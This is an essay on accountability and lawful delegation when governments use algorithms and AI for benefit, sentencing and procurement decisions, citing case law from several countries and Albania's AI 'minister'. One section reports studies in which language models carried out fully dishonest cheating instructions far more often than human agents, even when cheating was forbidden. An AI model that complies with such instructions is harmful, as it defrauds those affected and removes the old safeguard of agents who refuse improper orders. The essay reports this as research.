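Legislators wrote the statute and passed the budget, and could have required testing before anyone used the model. But the legislature includes members who voted against the law, and a general law may not mention software. Legislators also have a conflict of interest, since those who blame the minister may be covering up their own part. In the second Dutch childcare inquiry, a parliamentary committee unusually blamed parliament too.

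### The company that built it

The developer usually understands the model best and profits from it. In *No One Should Trust AI* (2018), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that software companies should be liable unless they can prove they took proper care, with records of who changed the code and why. She rejects the excuse that AI is too complex for this kind of accountability. She points out that human brains are harder to inspect than any program, yet societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries.

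The company's defence is that it does not control what customers do. Suppose that at the company's recommended threshold, the housing model flags 100 of 10,000 claims, of which 60 are fraudulent. To catch more fraud, the agency lowers the threshold, and the model now flags 1,000 claims, of which 90 are fraudulent. The number of honest claimants under investigation rises from 40 to 910, and the agency is responsible for the extra 870. If the company had hidden a defect that made the model treat frequent movers as suspects, it would bear much of the blame. Responsibility is harder to divide with general-purpose models, because a company may sell one without knowing that anyone will use it to judge benefit claims.

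### Could the AI system itself be responsible?

IBM warned in a 1979 slide, recalled in the Blog of the APA (2023), that a computer can never be held accountable. A distinction in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) helps to explain why. Hobbes separated the actor, who speaks or acts on someone's behalf, from the author, who gave him that authority and owns what he does. (Bovens uses "actor" differently, for whoever owes an explanation.) An ambassador who signs a treaty on his king's instructions binds the king. Hobbes thought that a bridge or a hospital could have a representative but could never be an author, since it cannot authorise anyone.

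On this view, an AI system that stops someone's benefits is at most an actor, and the government is the author. The comparison fails when the system does something nobody authorised. A human ambassador who exceeds his instructions is responsible for doing so, but an AI system cannot be, so responsibility must fall on the people who gave it the power to exceed its instructions.

Some lawmakers have considered treating machines as legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for repairing the damage they caused. The idea has a precedent, since companies are already legal persons. A robot's insurance fund could pay a victim who could not prove that anyone was at fault.

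In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected to making AI systems legal persons because people would use them as a shield against liability. They cite the International Tin Council, which governments had created to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, and when creditors sued the member states, English courts held that the council was a separate legal person and that the states did not owe its debts. Bryson calls AI legal persons "the ultimate shell company". She adds that legal penalties work because humans suffer when they lose money, status or liberty, and nobody today knows how to build an AI system that such losses would deter in the same way. Penalties can deter companies because the people who run them can suffer.

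Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to the Catholic World News report *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. Something can have rights without being responsible for harm, since the law protects dogs from cruelty without holding them liable for bites. But his warning is convincing about personhood as a way to assign liability, especially in government. The state can already compensate its victims, so making an AI system a legal person would add little except another party to blame.

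### What people do when they can delegate

Officials have a reason to delegate more decisions to machines if doing so reduces the blame they face. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies in which participants read about gender discrimination in hiring by either a person or an algorithm. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable, mainly because they did not think an algorithm could be prejudiced. They also gave companies less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality.

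This finding and Elish's, that people blame humans too much, can both be true if blame moves away from the organisation and falls on the operator when there is one. Either way, senior people escape much of the blame. However, the participants were judging employers, and voters may judge a minister differently, if only because many already support or oppose the minister's party.

Delegation may also change how people behave before anything goes wrong. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. Around 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but 12–16% were honest when a machine reported for them and they only had to set its goal on a scale from accuracy to profit. Requests for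 cheating increased whether or not people had chosen to delegate.

Giving software a goal seems to let people cheat without explicitly telling it to. The equivalent in government might be a minister who asks for large savings and leaves the method to the software. Rolling a die for pennies is very different from managing a welfare budget, but the minister has more to gain and more people between himself and the result.

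The researchers also had people give written instructions to human agents and to language models. People did not always ask the models for more cheating, but the models were far more likely than the human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicitly forbidding cheating in that task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Those models are now out of date, and newer ones may comply at different rates. Even so, clerks who refuse improper orders are an old safeguard against bad government, and an agency that replaces them with software should check whether the software ever refuses.

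### Accountability without blame

Blame depends on what a person did and knew, but an office carries duties regardless of either. Lord Carrington resigned as British foreign secretary when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, though the official inquiry later declined to blame the government for the invasion. A minister can likewise have a duty to explain why a model stopped the woman's benefit, to repay her, and in a grave case to resign, even if he did nothing wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into several gaps, and distinguish a gap in culpability from a gap in public accountability. Giving these duties to an office can close the accountability gap even when nobody is culpable.

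It is fair for ministers to lose their posts over failures that were not their fault, because nobody has a right to be a minister and those who accept the job know its terms. Prison or financial ruin would punish the innocent, so those penalties should require proof of fault. A caseworker who needs her wages has not accepted the same terms as a minister, so responsibility without fault should fall most heavily on the people with the most power. Taxpayers who did nothing wrong also have to pay for compensation, but the treasury kept the money that the agency wrongly withheld, and it is fairer to spread the remaining cost over millions of people than to leave it with the victim.

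A more serious problem is that duties of office can let guilty people escape. Thompson complains of officials who "take responsibility" and suffer no consequences, and criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. If a careless minister and an unlucky one face the same consequences, neither has much reason to be careful. And if ministers lose their jobs over every error, they will try to hide errors. It would be better to require explanation and repair after every error and keep dismissal for grave failures and cover-ups, though inquiries would still have to look for fault.

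Thompson proposes assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong. Particular people would have the job of monitoring how an organisation works and changing it or recommending changes. They would need to be independent of the organisation but know it well, and he admits that these requirements conflict, since the best information often comes from friends inside. He also admits the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more. In the housing agency, one named official might receive a monthly list of the refusals that tribunals had overturned and have the power to switch the model off. If the list showed that the model kept flagging people who had moved often, and she did nothing, it would be fair to blame her.

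## May a legislature or minister hand a decision to a machine?

Locke argued in the *Second Treatise* (1689) that a legislature cannot transfer its power to make laws. The people choose their lawmakers and agree to obey the laws those lawmakers make. This gives the lawmakers the power to make laws, but not to appoint other lawmakers. A legislature that let somebody else legislate would be using a power it never had, and citizens would have no duty to obey the resulting laws. Similarly, a babysitter can decide when the children go to bed, but she cannot hire a replacement and go home, even if the replacement is better with children.

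Locke's argument applies to any recipient, whether a committee of professors or a machine, however competent. But he was writing only about making laws, and he expected magistrates and judges to apply them. A program that compares incomes with a limit parliament set is applying the law. Statutes have gaps, though. Whoever decides that a one-off payment counts as "income" is making a small amount of law, and no modern parliament has time to settle every such point itself.

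Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, draw on early Protestant political thought to restore something close to Locke's strictness. They would allow an algorithm only if the people subject to it had authorised it through their representative institutions, and would let bodies such as tenant councils and tribal governments reject it. That could work for software that manages a single housing estate, but a national benefits system would be hard to run if every town could opt out. Most states have instead let legislatures delegate decisions subject to conditions.

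### The American conditions

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, yet agencies write far more binding rules than Congress passes laws. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has allowed this if Congress gives them an "intelligible principle", meaning it makes clear what policy they must pursue and where their power ends. The test is easy to pass. The Court has accepted instructions to regulate in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" rates, and it has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935. One of those statutes let the president ban shipments of certain oil products but gave no criterion for when to do so.

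The Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet services, mainly for poor and rural Americans. Phone companies pay a percentage of their revenue into it. Each quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) calculates the percentage by dividing the fund's projected costs by the companies' projected revenue. A private non-profit company makes these projections. In early 2022 the percentage was 25.2%, so a company expecting $1 million in revenue owed $252,000. The Court upheld the whole arrangement by six votes to three, because Congress had specified who should benefit and had limited the subsidies to services that are essential, affordable and widely used.

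The part about the non-profit matters more for AI, because agencies usually buy their models from private companies. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. In 1940 it upheld a law that let coal companies propose prices, which an agency could accept, reject or change. The fund's administrator resembles the companies in the later case because it may not make policy, it must ask the FCC when a rule is unclear, and anyone it harms can have the FCC review the matter afresh.

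An agency that used a model on the same terms would probably be on safe ground, but the terms are demanding. A language model that meets an unclear rule may choose a reading and carry on. The administrator's revenue figures are also sums that anyone can check, unlike a risk score. However, the Court required little final approval. Once the FCC publishes the percentage, it has 14 days to make changes, and if it does nothing, the percentage is treated as approved. That seems acceptable for one number every three months, but it would be a poor way to approve thousands of benefit refusals a day.

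### Officers and their agents

The American constitution also governs who may hold power inside the government. Its Appointments Clause requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint every "officer". The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2025) defines an officer as someone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority.

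In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court considered the in-house judges who heard cases for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Commission staff had hired the judges, but the Court held that they were officers whom the commission itself should have appointed. It ordered a new hearing for Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser whom one of them had penalised. *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) involved more than 200 patent judges who could cancel patents without review by any superior. The Court held that their decisions could not be final, and it gave the director of the Patent Office, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, the power to overrule them. Without that power, voters could not have held anyone responsible for the decisions.

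Nobody can appoint a computer program to an office, so any authority it exercises must belong to someone else. Gelblum, in *Distinguishing Administrative Delegations from Constitutional Offices*, argues that officers may pass tasks to civil servants who act as their agents, because this does not create a new office. He is writing about people, but his reasoning can extend to software that an officer supervises and can overrule. *Offices and Administrative Delegations* (2024) adds that the delegation lapses when the office falls vacant, because an agent acts in the officer's name. If the same applies to software, a model that refuses benefit claims for an agency's director would have to stop when she resigned, unless someone validly took her place.

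In *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, the Supreme Court tightened presidential control further by striking down the law that protected members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause (DLA Piper, 2026). In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to reach other commissions that issue binding rules or decide claims. The ruling makes whoever supervises an agency's AI more directly accountable to voters through the president. It also lets a president who wants a harsher model dismiss a commissioner who objects, and changing one model's instructions can alter thousands of decisions at once.

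### Can an algorithm satisfy these tests?

In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue that a legislature or minister may hand a decision to a machine. They think many uses raise no real legal difficulty, such as sorting mail or choosing which pipelines to inspect. If an agency may pick inspection sites at random, it can hardly be breaking the law by using an algorithm to pick them better. The harder cases are those where an algorithm determines an outcome that courts can review. They imagine one algorithm that shuts down a pipeline when it predicts a leak, and another that chooses a workplace safety rule by simulating how employers would respond to each option.

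Their main argument starts from the fact that every machine-learning system needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise. If "the public interest" is intelligible enough for the courts, they reason, a precise and measurable goal must be too. They add that the courts distrust private delegates because private parties have interests of their own, while an algorithm optimises only for the goal officials give it. Officials can also reject its output or switch it off.

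Finally, Coglianese and Lehr compare algorithms to measuring instruments. In their view, a well-specified algorithm is no more a delegate than the thermometer an official uses to decide how cold to store fish. An appeals court once let the FCC use audience figures from a private firm, Arbitron, to decide how many radio stations one company could own, because the FCC still judged what served the public.

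Calo and Citron (2020), in *The Automated Administrative State*, doubt that an objective function is anything like an intelligible principle. An invented example suggests why. An agency can set its fraud model to miss 40 frauds and wrongly stop 20 honest claims, or to miss 10 frauds and wrongly stop 80 honest claims. If a wrongful stop counts as much as a missed fraud, the first setting is better, with 60 errors against 90. If it counts a quarter as much, the second is better, with a weighted total of 30 against 45. Both objectives are precise, but a statute that tells the agency to "prevent fraud" does not settle which one to use, and the choice determines whether the agency wrongly stops 20 honest claims or 80.

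The Supreme Court also held in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that an agency cannot rescue an unlawfully vague statute by adopting limits of its own. The principle has to come from Congress, so an objective written by an agency or its supplier cannot supply it. Coglianese and Lehr mostly discuss a Congress that knowingly authorises machine learning, and they expect it to state the goal. If Congress also fixed the weights, it would be giving more guidance than it usually gives human officials. Their argument is therefore a good reason for legislatures to set the objectives of important models, but a weaker defence of agencies that set them quietly.

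Some of their other points are out of date. Language models can now draft a whole rule, whereas Coglianese and Lehr wrote in 2017 that people would have to supply the possible rules and the algorithm would only choose among them. A company has also trained such a model towards the company's own goals before any official gives it instructions. Coglianese and Lehr expected judges to defer to an agency that read "the Secretary" in a statute as including the Secretary's software, but the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024. Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, suggests that this change, together with the Court's demand for explicit authority on major questions, now achieves much of what a stricter limit on delegation would have achieved.

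The thermometer comparison works for some systems, such as a leak detector, which an engineer can check by inspecting the pipe. A fraud score cannot be checked this way, because whether a claimant committed fraud is partly a legal judgement about what she knew and intended.

The usual justification for delegating to agencies is that they have expertise and can adapt to circumstances in a way that legislatures cannot. Calo and Citron's deeper objection is that an agency gives up both advantages when it relies on software it does not understand. In a footnote, they ask why a legislature that liked automation would not just hire the software company directly.

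Nurses in Arkansas used to visit disabled people at home, work through 286 questions and decide how many hours of care each person needed. In 2016 the state replaced the nurses' judgement with an algorithm. It recorded an amputee as having "no foot problems", which reduced his care. Some of the people who lost hours sued; their care had fallen by an average of 43%. In court, their lawyer asked the algorithm's author to work through one plaintiff's case by hand, and the author found a mistake that nobody at the agency had noticed.

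Calo and Citron rely on cases that went to court, which are likely to be among the worst, and most of them involve state agencies using fairly simple software. They still want agencies to adopt technology where it adds to the agencies' expertise. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai tell administrators to ask whether a tool is likely to do better than current practice, which has plenty of human error and bias. Arkansas's system would have failed both tests, but a model that helped the state's nurses spot needs they had missed might have passed.

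### When an official's decision is the minister's

British law reaches a similar position through different reasoning. In 1943 the owners of a food factory complained that a civil servant, rather than the responsible minister, had decided to requisition it. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works*, Lord Greene said that ministers have too many powers to exercise each one personally. In law, the official's decision is the minister's own, and the minister must answer to Parliament for it. He must also answer for giving important work to somebody too junior to do it competently.

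The principle has limits. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, because the secretary of state had not personally considered the order that detained him. Many people had assumed a junior minister could make such orders, and in 2023 Parliament legislated to validate them.

In *Carltona*, Lord Greene allowed officials to decide in a minister's name because no minister could make every decision personally. That reason could also support the use of computers, and it applies even more strongly to a department with millions of claims. But Lord Greene assumed that the minister could question and discipline the officials, and that they might warn him if a policy was going wrong. The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make the secretary of state's benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for operating it, so British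 lawmakers did not leave the matter to *Carltona*.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court had to decide whether a computer-generated letter was a decision. In December 2014 the tax office told a man named Pintarich that he could settle his debt with a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid, but the office then demanded more interest. An official had typed the details into a template but had not read the finished letter before it went out. Two of the three judges held that a decision requires somebody to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. Nobody had concluded that the office should waive the extra interest, so the letter was not a decision that bound the office.

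Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to change as machines take over more of the work. He was right about the consequences. The majority's rule lets an agency disown a letter because its staff did not think about it, even though the recipient could not have known that. The rule might sometimes help a citizen, for instance if nobody had thought about a demand for money, but it could also leave her with no "decision" to appeal.

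Several Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating the computer's output as a person's decision. Under the Social Security (Administration) Act, the head of the department may arrange for programs to make decisions, and the law counts these as the department head's own. The Migration Act has a similar rule for the immigration minister, who can also substitute a more favourable decision if the program has malfunctioned.

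Treating a program's decision as an official's is a fiction, but it is useful because it gives people a decision to challenge and an official to bring the challenge against. It doesn't ensure that the official knows what the program is doing, and it can't make an unlawful method lawful. Robodebt's income averaging would have been illegal even if the department head had done the calculations herself.

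### Germany, France and Italy

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court requires an unbroken chain of democratic legitimation between the people and everyone who exercises state power. One part of the chain is personal and runs from voters through parliament, the chancellor and ministers to the officials they appoint. The other part is the control that statutes and ministers' instructions have over what officials decide. A computer program cannot have the personal link, because nobody appoints it to an office. A simple program can satisfy the other part better than a person can, because it has no ability to disregard its instructions.

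Section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act, as introduced in 2017, lets an agency use a machine to issue a decision without human involvement if a legal provision permits this and the agency has neither discretion nor any margin of judgement. This can cover a routine tax assessment, but not a decision on whether someone's circumstances justify an exception. The rule is clear and cautious, but programmers still exercise judgement when they interpret the law, as they did for the Dutch student grants.

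In decision 2018-765 DC, France's Constitutional Council reviewed a law that widened the range of individual decisions agencies could base on an algorithm alone. Some senators complained that the government was surrendering its rule-making power to machines. The council disagreed, because officials would have to define the rules and criteria in advance, and the algorithm would only apply them to each person. So an agency could not rely solely on an algorithm that could revise its own rules without the responsible official's control and approval. The official must also understand the system well enough to explain how it treated the person concerned.

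The council's reasoning extends to language models, even though most of them don't keep learning in use and so seem to fall outside its ban. Nobody defined in advance the criteria a language model uses to assess whether a claimant's story is plausible, so an agency that let one decide alone would have trouble showing that officials had made the rules, even if the model never changed.

Italy's Council of State, its highest administrative court, ruled twice in 2019 on an algorithm that assigned teachers to schools. The algorithm sent some teachers far from home and gave lower-ranked colleagues posts nearer to the places both had asked for. In April the judges held that such an algorithm is an administrative rule, which officials must write and courts can review. In December they added that every decision must be attributable to the public body that holds the power to make it, and that this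 body must be able to check the algorithm's logic and results.

In the December ruling, the Italian judges departed from German law by seeing no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of decisions that involve discretion. Their test is whether the responsible body can really vouch for the result. This test is more flexible than section 35a, but it may be harder to meet when the model is opaque.

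### Lessons from a century of delegation

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, turns the subject around by asking what administrative law can teach people who want AI's help with governing AI. Legislatures have long delegated to agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their original purpose. An advanced AI system poses the same two problems. He draws five lessons:

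1. Overseers can balance control against competence. If they second-guess every technical choice, they lose the benefit of delegating, and if they never check, the agency goes its own way.
2. Delegation should have a specific and limited purpose. Caputo suggests that people should design, or closely direct, the rules on critical risks and on military uses of autonomous AI.
3. Good procedure can partly make up for a lack of understanding. A judge who cannot tell whether a pollution limit is correct can still check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons.
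4. Members of the public should have a say before a rule takes effect, because they often know things that the experts do not.
5. It is sometimes sensible to rely on somebody more expert than oneself.

One of his examples is the threshold at which an AI company must run a full set of safety tests on a new system. An AI could do the research and propose a figure under clear instructions, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. Caputo is especially optimistic about the third lesson because researchers can inspect a model's internal workings, which may eventually reveal more about its reasons than a court can learn about an official's.

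He concedes that his analysis is preliminary. It gives no rules for deciding when a particular delegation is acceptable, and he accepts that administrative law does not fit many of the problems AI raises. He also warns that the Supreme Court is rethinking the foundations of administrative law. The Court's decision in *Slaughter* has since overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent he cites to show that agencies often act with substantial independence.

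Caputo's comparison also makes it easy to miss that administrative law works on agencies because they are staffed by people. When a court sends a rule back for better reasons, officials have to redo the work, explain the defeat to their superiors and perhaps face a committee. An AI system loses nothing when it is asked to try again. Procedures like his should therefore bind the officials who run the system, with consequences for them when it fails.

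### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. It had started that January as an assistant on the government's online services portal. Rama gave it responsibility for public procurement, where corruption has been a persistent problem. He said Diella would take over decisions on tenders step by step, and that tenders would then be free of corruption.

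Legally, the minister was Prime Minister Edi Rama. The president's decree made him responsible for setting up and running Diella, the virtual minister. Under Albania's constitution, only a person eligible to sit in parliament can be a minister, and ministers run their departments on their own responsibility. If Diella picks the winner of a road contract, an official or public body with the legal power to award it still has to adopt the choice. Otherwise, a losing bidder could reasonably argue that nobody had awarded the contract.

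Diella did address parliament in a video that September, telling members that it had come to help people rather than replace them, while the opposition protested. But giving a speech is different from answering questions. Members of parliament can question Rama, and he is bound by his answers in a way that a language model is not. They can also bring down his government. Rama can switch Diella off, but that would inconvenience its users without penalizing Diella.

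An American court would want an officer who could overrule Diella's choices. German law would rule out full automation wherever choosing the best bid calls for judgement, as it often does. French law would require officials to set the criteria beforehand. Italian judges would ask whether the contracting authority could check how Diella had reached its result. All four countries could accept Diella as an adviser, and Rama could then answer for it much as a British minister answers for a civil servant.

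The title "minister" adds nothing useful to that arrangement and could do harm if Rama blamed Diella for a bad contract. Rama had a serious reason for involving a machine, since software does not take bribes. But people choose the criteria, write the tender documents and control the system, and a company that used to bribe the official who picked the winner may try to bribe those people instead.

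### Which decisions can a machine make?

The easiest decisions to delegate follow a settled rule, can be reversed and are open to review. A machine can work out a tax bill from agreed figures. If it gets the sum wrong, the taxpayer can point to the error and the state can refund her. Coglianese and Lehr would add choices that the law already leaves to an agency's discretion, such as where to send inspectors, as long as the agency does not discriminate.

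At the other end, Engin and colleagues describe a "non-delegable core" of decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. They want a person to take part in making each such decision, however good the machine is. They argue that writing the machine's rules is not enough, because rules written beforehand cannot settle these cases.

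That answer is convincing for moral judgement but less so for coercion. A speeding fine is coercive, but a camera and a fixed penalty can handle most cases fairly if drivers can appeal. Imprisonment is coercive too, and no later correction can give back the months in prison. Whether a machine may decide seems to depend on how much judgement the case needs and how much harm a mistake would do before anyone could correct it. By that standard, an agency may have to treat granting a claim differently from refusing it. If a machine wrongly grants housing benefit, the public loses some money, but if it wrongly refuses, the claimant may lose her home before the tribunal hears her appeal.

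A legislature could therefore let the machine approve claims that clearly meet the conditions and require an official to decide the rest. The legislature would still have to set the income limit itself and say how many wrongful refusals it would accept to prevent one fraud. Locke's argument applies most directly to those choices, because they make the law.

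## What must the state explain, and to whom?

When an agency refuses someone a benefit, she needs to know what counted against her so that she can correct a mistake or appeal. Other citizens have no good reason to see her file, but they need to know how the agency's system treats people in general, because they elect the government that runs the agency. An explanation that helps one of these audiences can be useless to the other.

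### The American test

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out three factors that judges should weigh when they decide what kind of notice or hearing the US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires:

1. What the person stands to lose.
2. How likely the current procedure is to take it from her by mistake, and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk.
3. What the government would lose by adding the safeguard, including its cost.

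George Eldridge argued that the government owed him a hearing before it stopped his disability benefits, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. It reasoned that such decisions usually depended on routine medical reports, that he could have a full hearing afterwards, and that holding one beforehand for everybody would be expensive.

Algorithms make the second factor hard to judge. A claimant cannot point out an error in a calculation she has never seen, and an agency that does not test its software does not know how often the software makes errors.

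### Teachers, care budgets and a prison sentence

Between 2011 and 2015 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with software from a private company, SAS. The program calculated the difference between the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests and the state average, then divided it by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A score of −1.99 put a teacher "below" average and −2.01 "well below". The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

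SAS would not show its formulas or code even to the district, and the district did not check the scores. *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a decision of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, records that the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, although he had far more access than any teacher. The district also would not promptly correct a score it knew to be wrong, because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might have changed everyone else's score too.

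The judge compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers could cross-examine the laboratory's director but could not have their urine samples retested, because the samples no longer existed, and an appeals court overturned their dismissals in 1982. The judge thought the teachers had a better case, because experts agree on how to detect cocaine but not on how to measure good teaching. He held that SAS could keep its secrets but that the district could not end careers on the basis of them.

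His ruling only allowed this claim to go to trial. The district then settled, agreeing to restrict its use of the scores and to pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to AFT, a national teachers' union. The teachers lost their other main argument, that the scores had no rational connection with effective teaching, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Even with a right to check how their scores were calculated, the teachers had very little protection against a bad formula.

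In Idaho, software set yearly care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor filled in a form about each person's needs, and the program added or subtracted money for each answer. One woman started with $24,476.75, lost $3,190.68 because of her age and gained $8,881.87 because of her living situation. People could see these sums, but when a budget fell from one year to the next, the state did not properly explain why.

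In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho found the program unreliable. The state had started with 3,512 records but could use only 733 to build it. Officials estimated that the program set budgets too low for 10% to 15% of people, but they had never checked. Staff had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered, but the state then abolished that review.

Appeals were little help. People had to show that they needed more money for their "health and safety", a term nobody had defined, and the state did not tell them why they had failed. A few points in the booklet where the assessor had scored their abilities could change a budget by thousands of dollars, but the state banned the booklet from hearings because a publisher owned the copyright.

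Judge Lynn Winmill applied the *Mathews* factors and found that losing care is serious, the risk of error was high, and written standards might save money by shortening hearings. A court order could keep the booklet confidential. He told the state to plan regular tests of the program, define its standard and let people use the booklet. The state also had to find each person a competent helper before confirming a cut, since many could not read the notice or argue against it.

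A settlement followed in 2016, and its terms included clearer budget notices and copies of the full assessment, according to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. But the state was slow to replace the program, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work, as the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports.

Eric Loomis had more to lose than the teachers or the Idaho claimants. He pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, but denied taking part in a drive-by shooting. The risk program COMPAS rated him high on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the ratings among his reasons for refusing probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, would not reveal how the program weighed the factors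 it used.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld the sentence. Loomis could check the 21 answers listed in his report, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that the scores were wrong. The trial judge had seen the same report and said he would have passed the same sentence without the scores. The ruling required future reports to warn judges that the method was secret, that nobody had validated it for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggested it might overrate the risk posed by minority offenders. SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records that the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

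The outcomes differ mainly because of how much each score decided. Houston had made low scores a ground for dismissal, and Idaho's program set the budget, whereas COMPAS was officially one factor among several. Loomis could also check more than the teachers could. Even so, the ruling against him is the least convincing of the three. He could confirm that he had 12 arrests without learning how heavily they counted toward his scores. A judge who reads the warnings learns that a score may be unreliable, but they don't help her work out whether it is wrong about the defendant. Nobody can test the trial judge's assurance that the scores made no difference.

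The teachers and the Idaho claimants also had organisations supporting them. Winmill awarded the Idaho lawyers $400,234 for four years' work, more than any claimant could have paid to dispute her own budget.

### Technological due process

The legal scholar Danielle Citron proposed a remedy in *Technological Due Process* (2008), before any of these rulings. American law protects people from unfair decisions through notice and hearings, and from unfair rules through public comment. Citron argued that automated systems can bypass both protections. Programmers can change policy without public comment, and the program then applies the changed policy to individuals without recording the reasons for its decisions. In Colorado, for example, programmers built hundreds of incorrect rules into a benefits system.

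Citron wanted every system to keep an audit trail showing which facts and rules produced each decision. Hearing officers would have to explain in detail how much they had relied on the computer. Agencies would test their software and let outsiders inspect the code.

A court that weighs the cost of these safeguards against one person's claim will tend to order too little testing. Suppose it costs $50,000 to examine a program and the claimant has lost $2,000. The examination seems out of proportion to that claim, but if the same error hit 1,000 people, their losses total $2 million. Citron's audit trail works best for programs that apply fixed rules. For a neural network, it would record what went in and what came out, but there may be no readable rule connecting the two.

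### The European right

European law gives people a right to information from companies as well as governments. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, someone subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Mondaq explains that, after a ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, a score can count as such a decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it.

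In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a woman could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. The credit company told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An expert for the Viennese court thought she should get the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

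The Court of Justice was more interested in whether she could understand the answer. According to its summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that she can see which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but the company might tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

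This handles secrecy better than Wisconsin's approach because someone independent can examine the method. Houston's solution of giving up the secret system is safer still when the user is a government, since a government can choose what it buys.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. It covers decisions that people base on output from most kinds of high-risk AI system, including those that assess claims for public benefits. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for these high-risk systems until as late as December 2027.

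### What a refused applicant learns

Suppose an immigration agency gives applicants one point for every €1,000 in savings and one for every 20 days they spent in the country last year, and takes off three points for each child. Anyone with at least 15 points gets a residence permit. A mother of two with €8,000 and 200 days has 8 + 10 − 6 = 12 points. The agency refuses her and tells her she would have received a permit with €11,000 in savings.

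The letter is useful. If she has €12,000, she can see that the agency used the wrong figure, and if she doesn't, she knows how much to save. But she would have received the same letter under a rule that required €11,000 from everybody. Under the actual rule, a childless applicant with the same 200 days needs only €5,000. The letter doesn't mention that each child raises the savings she needs by €3,000, so she has no reason to ask whether that is fair or even lawful. It also doesn't mention that 60 more days in the country would have been enough.

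Computer scientists call this kind of explanation a counterfactual. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that counterfactuals help people get what they want while giving the state more power over them. Whoever chooses which change to mention can steer the applicant's life. The explanation also presents the refusal as her own shortcoming. If she adapts to the rule, the system will look more accurate and be harder to reform.

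She gives a more troubling example from child protection. If parents learned from a program that they could keep their child by moving house or getting mental health treatment, most would feel they had to comply, without knowing why it would help. She also discusses "Catch and Revoke", a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025, which used AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. A student might learn that deleting two phrases would have saved her visa. Other students would then avoid those phrases, but still nobody would know how officials had defined support for terrorism.

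Pamuk overstates the problem in a case like the residence permit. The agency already had the power to refuse the mother before it explained anything, and she would depend on it more if it explained nothing. But Pamuk is right that the agency should do more than send the letter. When the rule is as short as this one, the agency can publish it.

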